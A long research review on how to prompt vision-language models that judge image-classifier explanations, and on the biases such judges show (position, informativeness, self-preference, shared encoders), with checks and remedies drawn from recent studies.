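A model judge might make fewer mistakes if it is prompted to describe or compare the images before giving a verdict (analyse-then-judge) rather than to give the verdict immediately (single-step). Writing the analysis takes more time and money, and it can make verdicts worse because the model may judge its own description instead of the images.

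### Four ways to reach a verdict

The two kinds of prompt cover at least four procedures, which differ in what the model can use when it decides.

| Procedure | What it can gain | What it can lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate verdict | It is cheap, and no written text comes between the images and the answer. | The model can't work out what each region is before comparing them. |
| Description and verdict in one reply | The model can name the parts and compare one feature at a time. | A mistake in the description stays in the text, and the verdict may follow it. |
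| Description passed to a second call that still sees the images | The second call can check the description and correct it. | It costs two calls, and the second may simply trust the description. |
| Description passed to a second call that sees only text | A cheaper text-only model can give the verdict, and the researcher knows exactly what it had to go on. | Anything missing from the description is lost. |

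A VLM calculates each new piece of text from the images and everything written so far. To give a verdict immediately, it has to identify the regions, compare them and choose an answer in a single calculation. Describing the images first spreads this work over many calculations, and the model can use early results, such as "this is the crown", in later ones, though it will also use any early mistakes.

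For a fair comparison, the two prompts should differ only in whether the model has to analyse the images first. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) contains a good pair. The model sees two images of an invented concept and has to pick which of two other images also shows it. With one prompt, it has to give the final answer line with no reasoning, and with the other, it has to think step by step first. The rest of the wording is the same.

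### Why "single-step" can be misleading

Many current models write reasoning text, often hidden from the user, before they reply. An instruction to answer in one word limits only the reply, so the model may still compare the two regions at length before answering "None". The researcher has then used an analyse-then-judge procedure without meaning to.

Allowing a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026), Claude Sonnet was allowed to think before saying which side of an image looked larger, but did so in only 31% of calls. Verdicts collected this way include some given after thinking and some given without it. Comparing the two groups wouldn't isolate the effect of thinking, because the model may think more often about difficult images.

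*One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) reproduces a published prompt with the opposite problem. The prompt asks the model to analyse two generated images step by step but forbids it to write any explanation, so a model without hidden reasoning can write only a score for each image before choosing the better one. Studies of model judges should therefore report the reasoning setting as well as the prompt.

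### A red crown and a red throat

Suppose a prototype shows the red crown of a woodpecker, and the classifier matches it to the red throat of a hummingbird. A judge that answers immediately could easily call the two crops similar, because colour is their most obvious feature.

An analyse-then-judge prompt could ask which body part each outline covers. The model can tell from the whole photographs that one region is above the eye and the other below the bill, and write "crown" and "throat". These regions don't match, like the cat's face and paws in the instructions from Davoodi and colleagues. Even a second call that sees only text could get this right, since the two words are enough to show that the regions differ.

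But if most raters accepted the match because both patches are red, naming the parts would lower the judge's agreement with them.

### Two kinds of "brown feathers"

Describing the images first can lead to a wrong verdict if the description leaves out a difference between them. For example, a model might describe both the narrow dark bars on a wren's wing and the broad streaks on a sparrow's back as "brown feathers" and conclude that the two regions match, although most people would see that the patterns differ. An immediate verdict might have been right, because the model's internal values can register differences that its description omits.

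If the first call gives two different images the same description, a second call that receives only text can't correct the error. A second call that includes the images can, if it compares the regions again. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) notes that a generic caption fits many similar images. Asking for details such as the width and spacing of the markings could help, but the same paper warns that such requests can increase hallucination. Descriptions can also create false differences, for example if the model calls one wing "barred" and a nearly identical one "striped".

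People have a similar problem, called verbal overshadowing, in which describing a face can make it harder to recognise later. In the original experiments, people who had described the face identified it correctly 22 to 25 percentage points less often. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that a replication across 31 laboratories found a drop of only 4 points when people described the face right after watching the video of it, but nearly the original effect with the original timing. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that step-by-step prompting also makes models worse at picking out a face from a set of faces with similar descriptions. Close-ups of plumage may well pose the same difficulty.

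### The nearest test on marked regions

No published study appears to have compared a single-step prompt with an analyse-then-judge prompt on prototype or concept pairs that have human labels. The closest comparison is in *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models could match a marked point in one photograph, such as a bicycle's pedal, to the corresponding point in another. The model chose from four points, so guessing would score 25%.

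The researchers divided the points into parts with common names and parts without, such as the place where a bicycle's handlebars join the stem. They also tested drawings of common shapes, such as stars, and of invented squiggles. They either made the model answer immediately or added an instruction to think step by step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models, all from 2025.

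| Model | Regions to match | Immediate answer (%) | Step by step (%) | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | Parts with names | 36.6 | 57.4 | +20.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | Parts without names | 32.4 | 42.2 | +9.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Parts with names | 53.8 | 65.3 | +11.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Parts without names | 40.3 | 47.9 | +7.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | +0.2 |
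| Qwen3-VL 8B | Invented shapes | 57.1 | 37.7 | −19.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Common shapes | 72.7 | 91.8 | +19.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Invented shapes | 40.2 | 42.9 | +2.7 |

On the photographs, thinking step by step raised the scores of all six Qwen and InternVL models in the main comparison by 5 to 21 points. Each group had more than 11,000 questions, so the margin of error on each score is about one point. The models often wrote the name of the marked part and looked for a part with that name in the other image, which explains why they gained more on parts that have names.

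The invented shapes are closer to the "brown feathers" case. All three Qwen models did worse when they reasoned in words, which Shahgir and colleagues attribute to misleading descriptions the models made up. The two Gemma models improved slightly. The information needed for the match was mostly available inside the models. When the researchers compared Qwen3-VL 8B's internal values for the marked regions directly, the closest match was correct 86.1% of the time. This figure is from the best layer of the network, which inflates it a little, but it is still far above the 57.1% for immediate answers.

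This test favours naming more than a similarity task would, because the right answer was always the same part of the same kind of object, even if the two parts looked quite different. One of the four options was also always correct, whereas a judge of prototype pairs has to decide whether there is a convincing likeness at all.

Reasoning also helped in *VisRes Bench* (2025), a set of visual puzzles. Open models scored near chance (25%) without a thinking mode and improved with it. The largest gains were on puzzles that involved reasoning about a single attribute. For GPT-5, the difference between a little reasoning and a lot was fairly small, so a long analysis may add little to a short one.

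### Agreement with people on related tasks

A model can solve more puzzles without agreeing more closely with human raters. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) measured agreement directly on the task of checking written reasoning about an image. Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) judged whether each descriptive step accurately described the image, and two people annotated 300 samples for comparison.

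With a plain prompt, the judge's faithfulness ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.66 with the human ratings. Faithfulness here means being true to the image, not to a classifier's calculation. Having the judge first write a detailed description of the image raised the correlation to 0.69, but asking for rationales as well lowered it to 0.65. With 300 independent samples, the 95% range around a correlation of 0.66 would be roughly 0.59 to 0.72, which includes both other figures. The judge rated the same samples with each prompt, so a paired test could detect smaller differences than this range suggests. However, the researchers picked the description prompt because it did best on these samples, which tends to exaggerate its advantage. The results are therefore weak evidence that a description helps or that rationales hurt.

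An older study, *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), found that extra analysis made verdicts much worse. It had VLMs rate written answers to questions about images, using a standard prompt that already asked for an analysis before the verdict. The researchers then added three more steps, in which the model considered the image and the question together and then each separately. For GPT-4V (2023), the correlation with human scores fell from 0.56 to 0.30. Its agreement with people on which of two answers was better, with ties allowed, fell from 68% to 56%. The researchers attribute the declines to errors carried over from the earlier steps, although their check on difficult items found that the extra steps reduced hallucinations. Both judges they tested this way have long been superseded.

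The same study replaced the image with a written description. GPT-4V's scores then correlated with human scores at 0.44, compared with 0.30 when it had neither image nor description. But when it had to pick the better of two answers, excluding ties, it agreed with people 87.8% of the time when it had the description and 86.8% when it didn't. That is a difference of about four pairs in a sample of at most 425. GPT-4V could evidently choose between many of the answers by reading them, without knowing what the image showed. A pair of bird photographs comes with no answers to read, so the result doesn't support judging prototype matches from descriptions alone. Another reason for caution is that in *Visual Thoughts* (2025), models that used images as intermediate steps did better than models that used text descriptions of those images, especially on hard problems.

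### Marking the evidence instead of describing it

The largest gain in agreement with people came from drawing on the image. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, tested whether generated images satisfied demanding prompts, such as one for a certain number of dice or a compass needle that points at the sun. Their evaluator, Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), follows a procedure they call evidence grounding:

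1. It draws a box around each relevant object, or a line along something like the compass needle.
2. It checks whether each mark is in the right place, and tries again if not.
3. A script works out the answer from the marks, for example by counting the boxes.

On 117 questions that needed this procedure, the evaluator agreed with the majority of three human annotators 80 times (68.4%) when asked directly and 107 times (91.5%) with grounding. This rise is too large to be a sampling accident. Even if all ten remaining disagreements were new ones caused by grounding, grounding would have corrected 37 answers and spoiled 10, a split that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

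However, counting dice has a definite answer that a script can calculate, while deciding whether two heads look alike does not. Prototype pairs also come with their regions outlined, so a single-step prompt already has some of this help. Grounding might still be useful for narrower questions, such as how many bars cross each wing. It takes an average of 59.5 model calls per image, though, and Hu and colleagues discard a task if the marking fails. On easy yes-or-no questions, the answers to a single direct question already agreed with people's answers 94.7% of the time.

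### What happens when text judges stop explaining

Studies of text-only judges have compared the two prompts more often. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) found that ChatGPT's ratings matched human ones at least as well when it analysed the text first or explained its rating afterwards as when it gave only a rating. An explanation written after the rating can't have influenced it, so any benefit in that case came from the request to explain. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024) found that asking for an explanation had a negligible effect on ratings of stories.

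*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the consistency of LLM judges instead of their agreement with people. The judges compared every pair among six answers to each of 650 questions, in both orders. The researchers counted how often a verdict changed with the order, and how many verdicts would have to change to produce a logically possible ranking. The standard prompt asked for a detailed explanation before the verdict, and most judges became less consistent when a modified prompt asked for the verdict alone. The results varied more on hard comparisons between answers of similar quality, where Qwen3-30B became 52% less consistent while strong models such as DeepSeek-V3 stayed about as consistent or improved.

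The same study suggests a useful alternative to analysing every pair afresh. When a judge wrote its criteria once per question and applied them to all the pairs, order-dependent verdicts fell by 16.1%, although consistency alone doesn't make a judge good. For prototypes, the researcher could fix a list of criteria in advance, such as body part, colour and pattern, so that the judge doesn't compare one pair by colour and the next by shape.

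### Does the model look again while it writes?

An analysis can correct a first impression only if the model keeps consulting the images. Models often write sentences such as "let me check the figure again", and Shi, Yang and colleagues tested whether they actually check it in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026). They built 800 pairs of similar images, mostly from mathematics problems, with a small difference that changed the correct answer. After a model had reasoned about one image, the researchers added a sentence about checking the image again, secretly swapped in the other image and let the model continue.

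Most models responded as if nothing had changed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the two sizes of Qwen3-VL (2025) that the researchers studied most closely. "Thinking" versions are trained to reason at length before answering.

| Model | No swap (%) | Swap, model says it will check (%) | Swap, user asks it to check (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, standard | 69.1 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
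| Qwen3-VL 8B, thinking | 76.0 | 36.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B, standard | 81.1 | 61.3 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B, thinking | 88.8 | 34.1 | 85.4 |

With 800 questions, the margin of error is about 3.5 points at most, far less than these drops. The thinking versions lost more accuracy than the standard ones, and accuracy fell further when the researchers kept more of the earlier reasoning. But the larger models regained almost all of their accuracy when the user asked them to check in a new message, even with all the old reasoning still in the conversation. After a swap, the 8B thinking model's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8% when the researchers doubled the weight it gave to the image while writing, so giving the image too little weight was at least part of the cause.

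The swap deliberately makes the earlier text wrong, whereas an ordinary description of two birds will usually be mostly right. The drops therefore show how little these models recheck the images, but they don't measure how many verdicts would become wrong if a model wrote an analysis first.

Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, tested short step-by-step reasoning on ordinary questions about depth and position, such as which of two shapes is in front. The reasoning significantly lowered accuracy in six of eight open models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points over 2,850 questions. Neutral filler text of the same length, placed in a separate message, changed accuracy by no more than 2.3 points, so the drop came from what the models wrote. They often described the wrong shape as being in front and then answered accordingly. When reasoning turned a correct answer about overlapping shapes into a wrong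 one, the model had still described the shapes correctly in about a quarter of cases.

The newest closed models did better. Step-by-step reasoning didn't hurt any of the six models Zhang tested, all from 2026. When a swapped image contradicted the text they had written, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the image. Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4, which Zhang ran with reasoning turned off, followed the text. Reasoning at the moment of answering may explain the difference, but the comparison can't prove it because the models themselves also differ.

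The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether a second look helps. Zhang found that showing open models the image again after their reasoning recovered at most 0.8 points, while in Shi and colleagues' experiment, a user's request to re-examine the image recovered up to 51. This is probably because Zhang's models had to answer at once, while Shi's were explicitly told to look again and had room to write a new analysis. If so, a second call should include the images and the first description, and also tell the model to compare the regions again and treat the description as possibly wrong. Neither study tested this with a separate call that starts a new conversation.

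### Choosing a prompt for prototype pairs

Analysing the images first is most likely to help when the difference has a common name, such as crown versus throat, and least likely to help with fine texture. A reasonable prompt would therefore have the model name the body part in each outline, then compare colour and pattern directly from the images without first describing them. Researchers can also use the names to find pairs that the model misidentified. The names don't explain the classifier, because a VLM's description of a prototype covers only what the VLM finds in it, as Elhadri and colleagues point out.

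Researchers could use the published answers from Davoodi and colleagues' workers to test this prompt against a single-step one. They should report results separately for pairs that show different body parts and pairs that differ mainly in texture, because a gain on one group could cancel a loss on the other. They would also need enough pairs to distinguish a real improvement from chance. Suppose the two prompts give different labels to 100 of 500 pairs, and the human label matches the analysis prompt on 60 of them and the single-step prompt on 40. Analysis then improves agreement by 4 percentage points, but two equally good prompts would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time. With 2,000 pairs and the same proportions, this would happen less than 0.01% of the time.

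## Which errors are model judges known to make, and how can they be detected?

Even with a careful prompt, a model judge can give a verdict for reasons unrelated to the regions it compares. Most of the evidence comes from judges of written answers or generated images, so it is largely unknown how large these errors are when models judge explanations of image classifiers. Researchers can still test any new judge for these errors, usually by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict and counting how many verdicts change.

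### Random and systematic error

A VLM usually generates its replies partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. In a 2024 study, Chen and colleagues ran each judgement six times and called it consistent if more than half of the replies were identical. When choosing the better of two written answers, GPT-4V (2023) was consistent 67.5% of the time and Gemini Pro Vision (2023) 54.7%. When scoring single answers from 1 to 5, GPT-4V was consistent 61.1% of the time and Gemini only 5.4%. Taking the majority of several replies reduces this variation.

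Judging more items reduces the effect of random error on an average, but not the effect of systematic error. Suppose people accept 36% of prototype matches and a judge accepts 10 points too many. The judge's measured acceptance rate will usually fall within 10 points of 46% with 100 pairs and within 1 point with 10,000, but adding pairs won't move it toward 36%. Repeating the prompt doesn't reveal systematic error either, since a judge that always prefers the first pair will give the same answer on every run.

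### Position bias

A judge has position bias if it favours an item because of where the item appears in the prompt. In an extreme case, Chen and colleagues found that when a prompt for ranking several answers contained the sequence "ABCD", the model LLaVA returned that sequence as its ranking in 88.2% of replies. They attributed this to LLaVA's limited ability to follow complex instructions, and found that adding more examples to the prompt reduced it.

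The order of the candidates still affects newer judges' choices. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model chose the best of three or four candidate images for each of 300 prompts. It picked the first image in 44.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% expected from an unbiased judge, and its choice changed with the order on 54.0% of prompts. The bias remained when the researchers replaced the letters labelling the images with arbitrary codes, so the letters were not the cause.

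The usual check is a swap test, which runs every comparison in both orders. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), a study of text-only judges, sorts the results into four groups:

- the same item wins both times;
- the same position wins both times, which is a reversal;
- the judge calls a tie both times;
- the judge calls a tie in only one of the two orders.

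Without a tie option, the reversal rate ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. A judge that tossed a coin would reverse 50% of its verdicts, so a high rate could mean either position bias or indecision. If the judge nearly always chose the first position in the reversed pairs, it has position bias, and if it chose the two positions about equally often, its verdicts are mostly noise. Adding a tie option can lower the reversal rate without making the judge steadier, because some reversals become a tie in one order and a preference in the other. In the version of the prototype task with "Both" and "None", a simpler measure is the share of pairs that the judge accepts in one position and rejects in the other.

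Randomising the order stops position bias from favouring one explanation method, but the bias still makes the methods look more alike. In Davoodi and colleagues' similarity task, people chose TesNet in 71.88% of the forced choices. If position decided 40% of a model judge's verdicts and the other 60% favoured TesNet as often as people did, TesNet's rate would fall to about 63%.

A stricter remedy is to keep only the verdicts that stay the same in every order. *When the Judge Acts* kept 46.0% of its prompts this way, and the judge's advantage over a random choice was 0.123 on those prompts, compared with 0.047 on all prompts. The discarded comparisons are probably the close ones, so an acceptance rate calculated from the rest describes only the easier pairs. Order can also change the similarity score of a single pair, as in PairBench. The natural response is to average the scores from the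 two orders.

Training can also reduce position bias. The judges in *VisionQ* (2026) compare the outputs of computer vision methods on a stated criterion, which is fairly close to comparing heatmaps. When the researchers moved every output along by one position, the base model still chose the same output on 37% of questions, and the trained judge did so on 58%. But changing the criterion altered fewer of the trained judge's answers than of the base model's. Training can therefore make a judge more consistent without making it more sensitive to the criterion. Researchers can check for this by giving the judge the same images with a different criterion, such as colour instead of shape.

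### Verdicts that barely depend on the image

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, gave VLMs an image, a question about it and two written answers, and measured how often the models chose the answer people preferred. Removing the image lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o (2024) from 66.5% to 65.5% on one benchmark and from 61.1% to 57.9% on another. None of the six models tested this way lost much more than 4 points.

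One proposed cause of model judges' errors is informativeness bias, a preference for the answer that offers more facts, context or explanation, even if the image contradicts it. In one example, the judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park, but the photograph didn't show the name. One answer was that the name couldn't be seen, while the other was a made-up name with the false detail that it was written on a bench. The judge chose the made-up name, although the same model gave the right answer when asked the question directly.

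To measure the bias toward informative answers, the researchers had GPT-4o mark the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when people preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% when they preferred the other one, a gap of 59.0 points. The gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) was 40.6 points. Length explains only part of GPT-4o's gap, which was still 44.6 points on answers of nearly equal length. The measure assumes that people chose the less informative answer because it was more accurate, so it overstates the bias if some of them just liked a short answer.

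Their remedy, BIRCH, makes the judge consult the image before it compares the answers:

1. The judge corrects each answer against the image and removes unsupported claims.
2. It merges the corrected answers into one reference text.
3. It compares the original answers with this reference.

BIRCH raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8% and cut its bias from 59.0 to 44.8 points. Across eight models and both benchmarks, it raised accuracy by 2.6 to 9.8 points. It roughly doubled the time per item for the one model that Zou and colleagues timed. Even with BIRCH, when people preferred the less informative answer, GPT-4o agreed with them less than half the time. In a simpler method, the judge first answers the question and uses its answer as the reference. This also reduced the bias but slightly lowered accuracy, because the judge rejected correct details that its own answer had left out.

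For explanations of classifiers, this bias is most likely to affect written explanations and lists of concepts. A judge could prefer a long list that includes a feature missing from the photograph to a short, accurate one. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier that explains its answers with concepts. VLM judges compared its explanations with ones written by other VLMs and chose the description with more informative visual concepts. They preferred the classifier's explanations in 88.7% of 5,000 comparisons with LLaVA-1.5 (2023) and 65.8% of 5,000 with Llama 3.2 (2024). Because the judges were choosing the more informative description, these figures are weak evidence of whether the concepts were in the photographs.

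Adding visual input can lower a judge's agreement with people. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o compare two AI agents that had attempted the same task on the web. Given both a written log of each agent's steps and a moving image of its screen, GPT-4o agreed with the original human vote 68% of the time. It agreed 79% of the time with the logs alone and 48% with the moving images alone, though it reported greater confidence when it had only the images. The test covered only 25 tasks, so the difference between 68% and 79% is about three verdicts. The human votes weren't very stable either. The majority of a new group of raters matched them on 63.2% of the tasks. This is weak evidence that images lower agreement, but a good reason to test whether an extra input, such as a heatmap beside the photograph, improves a judge's agreement with people.

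Removing the image is a simple check for judges of written explanations, but it doesn't suit prototype pairs, which consist only of images. Replacing both regions with grey squares wouldn't work either, because two grey squares look alike. A researcher could instead move one outline to an unrelated part of the same photograph, such as a branch, and count how often the judge still accepts the match. A judge that relies on recognising the species would probably accept many of these mismatched pairs.

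### Irrelevant context and prompt wording

In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLM judges can ignore an image when told to. The judges labeled how literally each of 200 sentences used a phrase such as "kick the bucket". They did this without an image, with an image of the meaning the sentence used, and with an image of the opposite meaning. They were told to decide from the sentence alone, so a sentence's label should never have changed.

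Across 13 judges, adding the matching image changed 20.5% of the labels and adding the misleading one changed 19.4%. The best judges changed fewer labels; for GPT-5.2 (2025), the figures were 10.0% and 9.1%, respectively. The image's content made little difference. When a judge gave different labels with the two images, the label moved towards the meaning in the misleading image only 37% of the time. The models always chose their most probable answer, so these changes were not random variation between runs, and repeating the prompt would not have revealed them.

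Agreement with the human majority hardly changed, at 54.4% without an image, 53.7% with the matching image and 54.7% with the misleading one. The judges gained about as many correct labels as they lost. A study that reports only average agreement would miss this instability. The instability would have little effect on the average if the changes were spread evenly over the explanation methods, but it matters much more when a researcher uses individual labels, for example to pick out bad prototypes.

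The same experiment measured sensitivity to prompt wording. When the judge could see the image, deleting the paragraph that told it to ignore the image changed 11.6% of the labels, or 7.7% for GPT-5.2. Rankings may be more robust than single labels. In *OpenVAM*, Hooshanfar, Kazerouni and colleagues (2026) used a judge based on GPT-4.1 (2025) to score written explanations of why people look at certain parts of an image. They report that the judge's rankings were stable across prompt variations and repeated runs.

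A researcher can check a judge of prototype pairs by rewording the prompt several ways without changing its meaning, then comparing each method's acceptance rate across the versions. If two methods differ by 5 points but rewording changes either one's rate by 6, the judge can't rank them. The "Both" and "None" format also adds irrelevant context, because the judge sees a second pair while it assesses the first. Showing the same pair next to several different pairs would measure how much this context affects the judgment.

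### Typical images preferred to correct ones

Some judges favour an image that shows a typical example of a category over one that matches the prompt. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, built the ProtoBias benchmark to test for this. "Prototypical" here means typical of a category and is unrelated to the stored image regions of a prototype classifier. One prompt describes an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch. The incorrect image shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong.

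The table shows the share of 900 pairs (300 of each kind) in which people or a model put the correct image first. ProtoScore is a version of Qwen3-VL-4B that the researchers trained on similar pairs.

| Rater | Animals (%) | People (%) | Objects (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human majority | 91 | 86 | 82 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 56 | 51 | 54 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B (2025) | 27 | 38 | 32 |
| ProtoScore | 95 | 91 | 98 |

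The models scored each image separately, and equal scores counted as a failure. Some failures may therefore come from judges that overlooked the branch and gave both images full marks, rather than from a preference for cats. To separate these causes, researchers can add pairs in which both images show equally typical animals.

ProtoScore's kappa with the human majority was only about 0.2, although its other results look excellent. Kappa is bound to be low when nearly all the labels are the same, so this doesn't prove that ProtoScore is a poor judge. A more worrying possibility is that it learned to score unusual subjects higher regardless of the prompt, because the correct image in every training pair had the less typical subject. Roy and colleagues present it as a first step, not a general replacement for existing measures.

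When models judge explanations, the same bias might lead them to prefer a heatmap that neatly covers a bird's head, or a match between two birds in the standard side view, over a less familiar but better explanation. ProtoBias does not show how large this effect would be, because its judges compared images with a written prompt rather than with other images.

### Missed detail

Collins, Bolton and colleagues (2026), in *SketchVLM*, had VLMs draw on images to show their reasoning, for example by tracing a path through a maze. Gemini 3 Flash (2025) rated the quality of the drawings from 1 to 5, and three people rated 750 of them with the same instructions. The people agreed closely with one another (a kappa of 0.84, weighted to penalise large disagreements more), but the judge's kappa with them was 0.51. The judge missed errors such as a line that cuts through a wall.

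The judge's agreement with people was among the lowest, at 0.40 to 0.44, for mazes in which the proposed path was impossible. People also found these mazes harder, since one of the three raters had a kappa of only 0.50 and 0.53 with the other two. Although the judge missed such errors, it scored more harshly than people did, averaging 2.40 across the five models compared with their 2.78.

An outline may stray from a wing onto the branch behind it, or a stripe may appear in only one of two regions. Both errors are about the same size as a line through a wall. A researcher can plant such errors, for instance by shifting outlines by a known distance, and find the smallest shift that changes the judge's verdict. Enlarged crops should help the judge detect them.

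Another option is to ask a second, stricter question about every high-scoring item. Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Accuracy* on descriptions of partly hidden traffic signs. One judge scored the quality of each description from 0 to 10, and a second, stricter judge decided whether it meant the same as a reference text. When at least half of the sign was visible, the strict judge rejected 22% to 32% of the descriptions that had scored above 7. When 30% or less was visible, it rejected 54% to 63%. Human readers mostly agreed with the lenient judge in a check of 49 descriptions, so a rejection is a reason to look again, not proof of a mistake. For prototypes, the equivalent would be to re-examine high scores for small or blurred regions first.

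### Self-preference and related judges

A judge may overrate outputs from its own model or related ones, perhaps because similar training makes them look familiar. Chen and colleagues found a slight preference of this kind in GPT-4V and none in Gemini. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports some self-preference in every model it covers, relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) and weak in GPT-4o. In a comparison among Qwen models, 9 of 12 scores suggested a preference for related models, but chance alone would produce at least that many about 7% of the time.

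Evidence from text-only tasks is mixed on whether model judges favor their own answers or those of models in the same family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own families, while Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower scores. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests answers to questions about child safety, found no strong pattern.

Collins and colleagues also looked for self-preference, because their judge belongs to the same family as Gemini 3 Pro, one of the models it rated. Compared with people, the judge underrated Gemini 3 Pro's drawings by 0.44 points and those of the other four models by an average of 0.37, so they concluded that there was no evidence of self-preference. However, that average is lowered by two weak models that the judge overrated. The judge widened Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5, its closest rival. The lead was 0.44 points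 in the human ratings, 1.44 in the Gemini judge's, and 0.67 in those of an unrelated judge, Kimi K2.6 (2026). The Gemini judge also ranked GPT-5 below Nano Banana Pro, another Google model, although people ranked GPT-5 higher. Something other than self-preference may explain its lower scores for GPT-5, but its ranking would have misled anyone without the human scores.

Self-preference could distort a comparison of explanations that VLMs write. It is less of a concern for prototypes and heatmaps, which don't come from a VLM. The best check is to measure the judge's errors against human ratings separately for each model or method. If human ratings are scarce, a second judge from another family helps. A panel of judges reduces the influence of any one member's preferences, and giving more weight to the judges that agree best with people may help a little. In *CAREBench*, a weighted panel had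 a kappa of 0.55 with human labels, compared with 0.50 for an unweighted one.

### When the judge and the classifier share an encoder

A VLM judge may also share the classifier's visual errors when it rates prototype explanations, because many classifiers and VLMs use visual encoders from the same few families, such as CLIP. Suppose the classifier's encoder gives almost the same embedding to a barred wing and a streaked back, so the classifier treats them as a match. If the judge's encoder also gives them almost the same embedding, its language model receives almost the same visual tokens for both regions and has little basis for telling them apart. The judge may then accept a match that people would reject.

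These errors would be concentrated in the pairs of regions that a prototype explanation shows. Those are the pairs that the classifier's encoder places closest together, and a judge with a similar encoder is most likely to be wrong about them. The judge could therefore do well on random pairs of bird photographs and still fail on the classifier's own matches.

This is an inference from how the models work, not an experimental result. The effect may be small in practice, because further training changes an encoder, and a judge given enlarged crops receives more detail than the classifier did. Choosing a judge from a different model family doesn't rule out the effect. In their study of concept explanations, Shi and colleagues did not use the VLM that wrote the rival explanation as a judge, to avoid self-preference. But their classifier is built on CLIP, and one of the two judges, LLaVA-1.5,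 also uses a CLIP encoder.

A direct test of whether sharing the classifier's type of encoder biases a judge would need two sets of pairs that people reject, one of the classifier's own matches and one of random regions. Two judges, one with that type of encoder and one without, would rate both sets. If the first judge is only more lenient, it will accept more pairs in both sets. If the shared encoder type causes the errors, the gap between the judges will be wider on the classifier's matches. This test is easier to run with open models, whose encoders are known.

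### Errors, checks and remedies

| Error | Check | Remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random variation | Repeat the same prompt | Take the majority of several replies | Follows from statistics, but does nothing for systematic error |
| Position bias | Swap the order and record which position wins | Keep verdicts that survive the swap, or train the judge | Tested on choosing images and on comparing vision outputs |
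| Informativeness bias | Remove the image | BIRCH | Tested on written answers, where much of the bias remained |
| Irrelevant context | Add or remove the context | Leave it out, or tell the judge to ignore it | The instruction failed to keep labels stable in a test on idioms |
| Sensitivity to wording | Use several prompts with the same meaning | Average over the prompts | Not tested in the studies above |
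| Preference for typical images | Use pairs in which the correct image is less typical | Train on such pairs | Tested on generated images, with weak agreement with people |
| Missed detail | Plant small errors of known size | Enlarge the region, or ask a stricter second question | The second question flagged doubtful scores for traffic signs; crops not tested in the studies above |
| Self-preference | Compare errors with human ratings for each model | Use an unrelated judge or a weighted panel | The weighted panel gave a small gain on text |
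| Shared encoder | Use classifier matches that people reject | Choose a judge with a different encoder | None; the error itself is an inference |

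## Which human judgements can be handed to a model, and how is that justified?

How much a judge's errors matter depends on why the researcher wanted human answers. People do three jobs in studies of image classifier explanations. They label what is visible, such as whether an outline covers a wing or the branch behind it. They report how convincing an explanation seems, for instance whether two regions look alike to them. They also use explanations to predict a classifier's answer or catch its mistakes, and the researcher records how often they succeed.

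Labels of visible things can be checked. If a model and a crowdworker disagree about whether a bird has a striped wing, someone can look more closely and settle it, and the model may turn out to be the better labeller. Ratings of how convincing an explanation seems can't be checked this way because they record people's reactions, so a model judge can only be assessed by how well it matches them.

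When a study measures how well people perform a task using an explanation, a VLM's score on that task can be used to predict the human result but can't replace it. If participants catch 60% of a classifier's mistakes and a VLM catches 90%, the VLM's score shows only how well a VLM performs with the explanation.

### Simulated participants

Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) tested such forecasts in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* by repeating a human study with seven language models as the participants. The original study compared written causal explanations, which give the reason for a decision, with written counterfactual ones, which describe what would have had to be different for the decision to change. They explained an app's decisions about either whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. Participants rated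 how helpful 16 explanations were, then predicted the app's decision in 16 new cases without explanations and said how confident they were.

The human study had nine statistical outcomes, such as whether the kind of explanation affected people's confidence. Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, reproduced six of them, the most of any model. All the models did best on the prediction task and worst on confidence. Larger models weren't reliably better, since Llama 3 8B matched the human study better than Llama 3 70B did.

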